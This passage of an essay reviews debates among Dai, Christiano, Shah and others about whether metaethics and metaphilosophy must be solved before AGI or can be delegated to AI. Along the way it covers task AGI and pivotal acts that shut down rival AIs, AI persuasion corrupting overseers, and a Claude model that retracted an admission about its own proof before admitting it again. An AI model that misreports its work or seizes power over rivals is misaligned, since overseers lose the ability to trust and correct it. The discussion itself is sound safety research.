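Christiano and Dai discussed one way bargaining between AIs could go wrong. Christiano suggested that two AIs with equal influence could create one powerful agent and flip a coin later to decide whose goals it would serve. Dai objected that this could be much worse for one side than the other. Suppose the winner gets 99 units of resources and the loser gets 1. An AI that values every unit equally values the coin flip as much as 50 guaranteed units. An AI that values the logarithm of its resources, so that each doubling is worth the same to it, would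 accept about 10 guaranteed units instead (the square root of 99 × 1). If the two sides accept a coin flip as the fallback when talks fail, the second AI has to bargain from a much weaker position. Christiano answered that a coin flip might be the natural fallback anyway, because an AI that doesn't mind risk can keep gambling until it has either lost everything or become strong enough to win a war.

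### A hundred years in a box

Jessica Taylor, whose post had started the 2017 discussion, proposed a test case in which an AI keeps a group of people safe in a box for 100 years while it gathers resources outside, then gives them control of those resources. The people can decide some questions in that time and leave the rest for another 100 years. Taylor admitted that the plan was unsatisfying in some ways, including that only the people in the box survive, but asked whether it would require solving metaphilosophy.

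Dai thought that 10,000 of the world's sanest and most philosophically able people might give a reasonable answer. Christiano thought that even one person with a day to think would be enough, and that more people and more time would improve the result. In his view, they only had to make some progress toward becoming wiser without losing their values, and they could then continue from there.

Dai also required that the people in the box be able to solve all the important philosophical problems eventually, including harder ones than they had met so far, since nobody else would be left to do it. They also had to leave an enormous amount of power unused until they knew how to use it safely. Dai asked how many would vote to go back into the box for another 100 years if they had no answer after the first 100. Christiano thought many would be happy to, because the box could grow into a small city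 and then a small country, where life would steadily improve.

Dai and Christiano also disagreed about security. Dai pointed out that an AI can copy itself and compare the copies, spread across different kinds of hardware, and move to avoid an attack, while a box of people can do none of this. Christiano replied that the same measures would protect the people once they were running as software, so the extra risk would last only until then.

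Resisting the power is the harder condition for a task AGI to meet, because its users aren't confined and can give it another order at any time.

### How much later hurdles matter

Christiano also offered a crude model of how much the prospect of later disasters should discourage someone from working on alignment. Let P1 be the probability that the world learns to coordinate before it builds AI that would be catastrophic without alignment. Let P2 be the probability that it learns to coordinate before the next hurdle, which could be a destructive technology or a disastrous philosophical error. The model assumes that the world is lost if it reaches either hurdle before learning to coordinate, unless the hurdle is AI and it has solved alignment.

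If there are no later hurdles, solving alignment raises the chance of a good outcome from P1 to 1, so it is worth 1 − P1. If there are, it raises the chance only from P1 to P2, and is worth P2 − P1. Christiano argued that later hurdles reduce the value of alignment by at most half:

P2 − P1 ≥ ½ × (1 − P1)

This is the same as claiming that if the world hasn't learned to coordinate before AI, it has at least an even chance of doing so between AI and the next hurdle.

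Suppose, for illustration, that P1 is 0.2, so that solving alignment would be worth 0.8 without later hurdles. It is worth half that, 0.4, if P2 is 0.6, and an eighth, 0.1, if P2 is 0.3. Christiano added that philosophical hurdles should make less difference than this, because he and Dai both expected destructive technologies anyway, and an extra kind of hurdle would only change when the next hurdle arrived.

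But the model measures the value of solving alignment, and the world can still be in trouble after alignment is solved. The chance of losing everything is then still 40 percent if P2 is 0.6, and 70 percent if P2 is 0.3. With P2 at 0.3, Christiano's model supports Dai's conclusion that a task AGI that works as intended doesn't make a good future likely. A pivotal act that buys time can be seen as an attempt to raise P2.

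Dai thought a probability of one-half was much too high. Christiano had argued elsewhere that AI could help with coordination as much as it helped to create destructive technology, but Dai didn't see how Christiano got from that argument to one-half.

Dai also thought that philosophical hurdles were worse than destructive technologies in one important way. Most unaligned AIs would want to prevent the destructive technologies too, so they would have a reason to cooperate. But they could exploit the philosophical difficulties of aligned AIs by moving ahead while aligned AIs wait for slow humans to decide how they can safely merge or improve themselves. Another participant doubted that unaligned AIs would reliably have this advantage, since their values might be just as hard to work out. The argument is weaker against a task AGI than against Christiano's plan, in which aligned AIs have to compete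 with unaligned ones. Once a task AGI has carried out a successful pivotal act and shut down its rivals, the danger comes mostly from people.

### Which problems can't wait

In 2025 someone asked Dai for the strongest examples of philosophical problems that couldn't wait until after people had built a corrigible AGI. Dai linked to an unfinished draft, posted as a comment under *Reminder: Morality is unsolved*. In it, Dai names metaethics and metaphilosophy as the central problems because they affect what it means for an AI to help someone. Dai thinks alignment researchers tend to imagine helping people like themselves, who doubt their own values and want to examine them carefully. An AI might help such people well enough by keeping them safe and giving them resources.

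According to Dai, most people aren't like that, and competition for status can push their moral values to extremes. Dai's example is filial piety in China, which intensified until people treated cutting off a piece of one's own flesh to make a medicinal broth for a sick parent as a moral example. To the people involved, this feels like moral progress. Dai argues that giving godlike powers to unreflective people whose values drift could be as catastrophic as a takeover by unaligned AI, because in both cases essentially random values would shape the universe.

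Dai has given a reason not to hand out the AI's power too early or too widely, but hasn't identified a philosophical problem that people must solve before they build the AI. A task AGI with a few reflective users might address this concern, if anyone knew how to choose those users. Dai's low opinion of most people's capacity for reflection rests on a few historical examples and a broad impression that careful philosophy is rare.

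One commenter on the draft was an anti-realist, someone who denies that there are objective moral truths. The commenter still shared the concern, because people can reflect badly on morality even if reflection has no single correct result. Dai welcomed the agreement on the practical danger but worried that people who assumed a mistaken theory of metaethics would make things worse.

The person who asked the original question proposed a way to find better judges. The world would develop a test of philosophical competence, search everywhere for talent, and let the people it selected think in isolation from public pressure. To keep them honest, there could be 20 groups, with a random draw to decide which group's conclusions to follow and a 30-year delay before anyone acted on them. Another participant liked the general idea but expected corruption and public opposition. Whoever controls the AI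 would also have to be aligned, which moves the problem "one matryoshka doll around the AI".

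## Whether AI can be relied on to solve the problems later

If people can build an AI that does what they ask, they may not need to do the philosophy themselves. They can ask it to help with metaethics, or hand the whole subject over to it. This is the strongest reply to Dai, because its proponents grant that the questions are hard and that people are bad at them.

### An AI that does what its user means

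A LessWrong user who had once shared Dai's worry set out the reply carefully, using a hypothetical AI that receives one command in ordinary language and from then on tries to carry it out as its operator intended. (Allowing only one command doesn't limit the example, since the command could be to obey certain people from then on.) The operator, perhaps the head of an AI company, sincerely holds ordinary democratic views about ethics and tells the AI to "maximize ethical goodness".

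Even a user who knows very little metaethics would say that "ethical goodness" could include things they hadn't thought of, that it doesn't give extra weight to their friends, and that its meaning wouldn't change if power corrupted them. An AI that follows the user's intentions should therefore avoid anything the user would now recognize as a mistake, including mistakes they might later be tempted to make. The worry about an obedient AI settling on bad ethics is then only that the wrong person will give the command.

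The author left one serious objection unanswered: people may no longer be sane when the time comes to solve the problems. A weaker AI might run an advertising campaign so persuasive that whoever controlled the obedient AI would sincerely order it to fill the universe with Coca-Cola, and it would obey. In this deliberately silly example, the user's values are corrupted before the command is given, when their intentions can't yet protect anyone.

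The reply also fits a task AGI poorly, because "maximize ethical goodness" is an open-ended instruction, and an AI that carried it out would be a sovereign. The users of a task AGI could ask for something bounded, such as a report on what goodness is, but then they would have to judge the report. Even an AI that knows its user wants the right answer may not know how to find it.

### Why philosophy is hard to copy

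*Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) is Dai's fullest attempt to describe what an AI would have to learn. Dai suggested that people turn to philosophy when a question confuses them and they have no established method for answering it. Unlike machine learning systems, people can sometimes notice that a case is strange. For example, someone wondering whether morality covers insects, or the learning algorithms inside an AI, can stop and think instead of applying a rule that worked for dogs.

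Philosophy might be a completely general way of solving problems, but it is painfully slow. People have made the best use of it by looking for faster methods. For example, they used philosophy to work out how to do science, so they no longer have to settle each scientific question by philosophical argument. Metaphilosophy would be an attempt to work out a faster way of doing philosophy itself.

Philosophers have nothing like a proof to end a dispute, so there may be no fixed number of rounds after which they can stop arguing. Dai compared philosophy to a theoretical computer, described by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can revise its answer any number of times. The computer counts as solving a problem if it eventually stops revising and its last answer is correct, but someone watching it never knows whether the current answer is the last one.

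If people had only one such machine and couldn't work out how it functioned, they could protect it or try to copy it. For philosophy, protecting it might mean halting technological progress while people think, and copying it would mean training an AI on what philosophers say and write. To explain why copying is risky, Dai divided philosophical reasoning into three parts. Philosophers propose arguments, evaluate them, and are changed by them in ways that affect how they propose and evaluate later ones. For example, someone who has taken the repugnant conclusion seriously may stop trusting their intuitions about large numbers without ever writing about it.

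An AI might learn the evaluating part from human ratings, and its developers could then search for the arguments it rates highest. Dai thought this might work, but saw no reason to be confident that the developers could leave out the other two parts. There are too few examples of philosophers coming up with new ideas for an AI to learn how they do it, and the changes inside their heads don't appear in the data. The AI might agree with good philosophers on every question anyone checked and still reach different conclusions in the long run.

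One commenter proposed building a series of better and better models of philosophy, checking them against each other and against human reasoning they hadn't trained on, and acting only on answers that most of the models rated acceptable. Dai replied that all the models could fail on whole classes of philosophical problems that nobody would test for because nobody would know they existed. Dai thought it much safer to put the best AI researchers and philosophers somewhere secure, with no time pressure, and let them decide what to delegate.

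Another commenter denied that philosophy solves problems. In their view, philosophers are good at asking questions and separating out small parts that a science can answer. That would leave less for an AI to copy, but it helps with Dai's problem only if some science can answer the question of what to do with the future.

### The analogy with badly drawn hands

In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), Dai compared AI's weakness in philosophy to the trouble image generators of the time had with hands. They could produce beautiful landscapes but gave people four or six fingers, or two thumbs, partly because good training pictures of hands were scarce and hands are a small part of most photographs. Good philosophy is also scarce in training data. Dai expected the weakness in philosophy to be much harder to fix. Developers can photograph more hands, they understand how hands work,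 and anyone can spot a badly drawn one, but none of this is true of philosophy.

A commenter suspected that the landscapes were just as bad as the hands and that people didn't notice, though others disputed this. If the same is true of philosophy, the problem is worse, because readers might not see the flaws in an AI's philosophy and so take it for good work.

Another commenter expected AI to become competent at philosophy by default, by reading the existing literature and learning from human feedback. If it didn't, the commenter argued, people would notice and wouldn't hand over power to it, just as they wouldn't employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. If people couldn't tell good philosophy from bad, the commenter thought researchers would do better to work on the more general problem that training rewards answers which merely look good. Dai replied that philosophical mistakes,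 such as locking in the wrong values, may be permanent. Dai answered many of the commenter's questions with "I'm pretty uncertain", and took that uncertainty as a reason for more caution.

Dai later added that AI had become a lot better at drawing hands, although the leading models in the first half of 2025 still miscounted fingers in a picture. That improvement is weak evidence either way about whether AI will get better at philosophy. It shows that an obvious weakness can be fixed quickly, but this one was in a field where everyone could see the errors.

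### Careful overseers

The most thorough debate about whether AI could help took place in 2019 in the comments on Dai's list of ways the philosophy could go right. Rohin Shah was most optimistic about corrigible AI whose overseers cared about philosophy. Dai answered that the overseers would also need protection from deliberate or accidental value corruption.

Shah saw deliberate corruption mainly as a problem of incentives, to be handled by policy. On accidental corruption, he argued that overseers who already worried about their values drifting would tell the AI so, and a corrigible AI would take care. Dai objected that competition would push companies to sell AIs that obey their customers, who may not be careful. If the AIs obeyed a few overseers instead, he added, those people would have tremendous power, which might corrupt them. Shah hoped that most of the power would lie with the overseers,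 and that governments would keep customers from seriously harming anyone else. He agreed that the overseers' power was a problem.

Dai then raised the danger that, in a fast-moving world, an AI's questions could corrupt the person it asks. Shah pointed out that such a question would presumably also corrupt people who thought of it on their own. The AI could help its overseers develop a theory of value corruption and hold back the dangerous questions until the theory was ready. This is a good answer if the questions can wait, which is more likely with a task AGI that has removed its rivals than with the competing AIs Dai had in mind.

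Dai thought metaphilosophy had an advantage over corrigibility, because an AI that could tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones might later undo the corruption. Shah asked why the overseers and a corrigible AI couldn't work on metaphilosophy together. Dai replied that metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so if people haven't made much progress on it by the time they have human-level AI, the AI probably won't be able to help much either.

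Shah distinguished two readings of Dai's claim. Dai might mean that if metaphilosophy is hard, AI can't help with it. But that would be true whether or not anyone worked on metaphilosophy now, so it gives no reason to start. Or Dai might mean that AI will be unable to help *because* people haven't worked on it. Shah saw no argument for that. An AI might infer from the neglect that people didn't care about metaphilosophy, but they could tell it that they did.

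Shah was right that neither reading supports Dai's conclusion. Dai gave a better reason later in the exchange, when he asked how people who hadn't solved metaphilosophy would know whether an AI was helping them or leading them astray. Early work could matter even if it doesn't make the AI more capable, because it could give people a way to check what the AI tells them. Shah said it was risky to rely on AI to pick up philosophical ability in some way nobody understands, and called this a strong argument for Dai's position.

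### Whether AI widens the gap

Dai also expected AI to speed up technology more than philosophy. Shah noticed that he had been conflating two claims. Technology may well keep advancing faster than philosophy, but the claim that matters for AI is that AI will make the gap grow faster.

Dai argued that the obvious way to automate philosophy, training on human examples, is risky, so people must either accept the risk or let philosophy fall behind technology. He added that companies will spend more on technical ability because customers pay for it. Shah answered that technology is also hard to automate, since experiments are slow and yield little data, while a lot of philosophy is available online. He expected AI to have roughly the same balance of abilities as people. He thought it might even be relatively better at philosophy, because humans are only just capable of it and there is more room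 for improvement, but he called these intuitions extremely fragile and probably wrong.

Dai thought there was at least ten times as much scientific and engineering writing as philosophy. He considered it more important that experiments let people push AI hard in science without going far wrong. Shah accepted this for AI trained directly on each subject, but not necessarily for AI that worked by assisting human reasoning. He remained optimistic but admitted he had no good arguments for his optimism, and he removed it from the newsletter item that had started the discussion.

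In recent comments on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Dai suggested that AI might slow philosophy down in absolute terms, by producing plausible arguments faster than real insights and by convincing people that their own bad ideas are good. But Dai also found it plausible that AI could speed up philosophy much more than science, since science may have to wait for experimental results. This is a real concession, because an AI doing philosophy can work as fast as it can think, though the lack of experiments also makes it harder to tell whether the work is any good.

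### Assistants, ladders and constitutions

In a 2025 exchange on the EA Forum, the philosopher Elliott Thornley described how a corrigible assistant might help with philosophy without having philosophical views of its own that it wanted to act on. When asked a question, it would set out all the possible positions, the most serious objections to each, the replies to those objections and so on. Human philosophers spend entire careers working out a small part of this, and later philosophers can't fully trust their work.

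Dai replied that the map grows exponentially. If every argument drew three responses, the tenth round alone would contain 3¹⁰ = 59,049 responses. Nobody knows how much of the map a given problem requires, and deciding which parts are worth exploring takes judgment. Philosophers who have read the same literature still reach different conclusions. Many people would be tempted to let the AI decide, especially if new technologies kept raising urgent questions.

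Thornley's own example of the difficulty was Derek Parfit's *On What Matters*. Parfit worked for decades on the book, which was meant to settle the central questions of ethics and metaethics, and persuaded very few philosophers. Thornley thought this was largely because they had different basic intuitions. A complete map would be valuable for showing exactly where two philosophers diverge, but they could both read it and still disagree.

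Most of the evidence on how well AI does philosophy today comes from the impressions of people who have tried it. Thornley found language models surprisingly bad at it, even at formal work that resembles mathematics. One Claude model's proof in population ethics included an axiom that turned out to play no part in the argument. The model's replies contained a near-admission of this, then a retraction, and finally an admission. Thornley suspected that the model's extended reasoning mode was off. He suggested that training data contains little bad mathematics but a huge amount of bad philosophy, and that developers can automatically reward correct answers in mathematics but not in philosophy.

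In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest post for the research organization Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog ranked current models above most undergraduates but below PhD students. That ranking may not hold for long, because models change quickly. Mathematical work can be judged without relying on such impressions. AI systems proved famous open conjectures in 2026, and software can check every step of a formal proof, so nobody has to trust the system that wrote it.

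Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger, gave about a 60 percent chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet they learned some philosophy, so an AI trained for general intelligence might do so too. Clay and Ontiveros, in a paper in *Metaphilosophy*, also expect AI to increase philosophical progress significantly and to affect the field comparably to the invention of writing.

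One of the blogger's proposals is for human philosophers to train an AI somewhat better at philosophy than themselves, which could then judge the next AI, and so on. This could work because people can often recognize better philosophy than they can produce. The judges would grade the quality of the reasoning, not whether they agreed with the conclusion. The proposal fails if at some stage the judges can no longer recognize work better than their own, or if equally skillful reasoning leads to incompatible conclusions. On a 2026 episode of Forethought's podcast, the interviewer Fin Moorhouse doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation would work as well as it needs to.

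The blogger thought a plan from the researcher Carl Shulman was more promising. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", or general approaches to reasoning. For example, one might rely on intuitions about particular cases, while another might prefer simple theories. The developers would see which AI did best at mathematics, science and forecasting, where they can check the answers, and then ask that AI about philosophy.

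Accurate forecasts would be evidence of good philosophical reasoning, since carelessness that ruins forecasts probably ruins philosophy too. But two constitutions that differ only in how far they trust intuitions about, say, the ethics of very large populations could give identical forecasts. They would get the same score, so the test couldn't show which one to trust on that subject. Checking whether the AIs agree, which the blogger also recommends, has a similar weakness if they all learned the same mistake from the same human texts.

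### Pause first, delegate later

Dai doesn't object to delegating philosophy to AI, and has spent decades trying to work out how to do it safely. But Dai still prefers to raise human intelligence first, and now proposes doing so during a pause in AI development. The enhanced people would solve metaphilosophy and the other problems of AI safety. They could then hand the rest of philosophy to a superintelligence, or decide on something else.

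Time alone wouldn't be enough to solve these problems. Dai (2026) objected in *The Long (Self-)Correction* that talk of an "AI pause" leaves open what the pause is for, while "long reflection" suggests that people's main problem is a lack of time to think. Dai thinks the deeper problem is that people aren't safe, whether as builders of powerful AI, as its overseers or as the source of its values.

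Dai's plan postpones the problems just as a task AGI does, but it depends on different things going right:

| | Task AGI and pivotal act | Pause and enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| What has to work first | An AGI safe enough for one large task | An agreement to stop, then a way to raise intelligence |
| Who holds off other AI projects | The AGI's operators | Governments, presumably |
| Who does the philosophy | People as they are, or fast software copies of them | People with greater ability |
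| What they control meanwhile | An AGI | No AGI |
| When they can delegate to AI | As soon as the operators choose | After they understand philosophical reasoning |

The operators of a task AGI could copy much of Dai's plan, using the AGI to enforce a pause while enhanced children grew up. But they would have an AGI throughout, and Dai expects people to handle that power badly. Dai's plan avoids the temptation but gives up the AGI's help in stopping others from building one.

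An EA Forum commenter objected that a pause might be ten times as useful later, once AI could help with the problems. Dai replied that there could be more than one pause. An early one would set a precedent and leave time to make later AIs better at philosophy, whereas waiting might produce AIs that are far better at science and at manipulating people. Dai agreed that if the world had the will for only one short pause, it would be unclear when to use it.

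Enhancement is also slow. A child born from embryo selection today would need about two decades to become a working philosopher, so the pause would have to last through many changes of government. Higher intelligence might not bring better judgment either. Parfit's critics were intelligent, and Dai believes that people often adopt moral views to gain status. More intelligent people could have the same motive and argue for those views more skillfully.

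It is also unclear whether metaphilosophy has the kind of solution Dai needs. Gordon Seidoh Worley, commenting under Dai's 2019 post, suspected that philosophy can often rule out bad answers without establishing a good one. Dai wrote on the EA Forum that people seem to need an account of good reflection so convincing that everyone ends up agreeing with it. Moorhouse's June 2026 interview with Dai for Forethought covered whether a good future needs such agreement or whether well-designed institutions would be enough. If institutions are enough, people could safely delegate much earlier than Dai's plan allows.

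Asked what to do if there is no pause, Dai suggested getting strategic advice from AI. Dai thought this might matter even more than philosophical advice, because people are terrible at strategy too. With a billion dollars to spend on AI labor, Dai might start by asking the AI what questions to ask. Dai acknowledged that it would be hard to know how far to trust the answers, or to convince the people in charge even if the answers were right.
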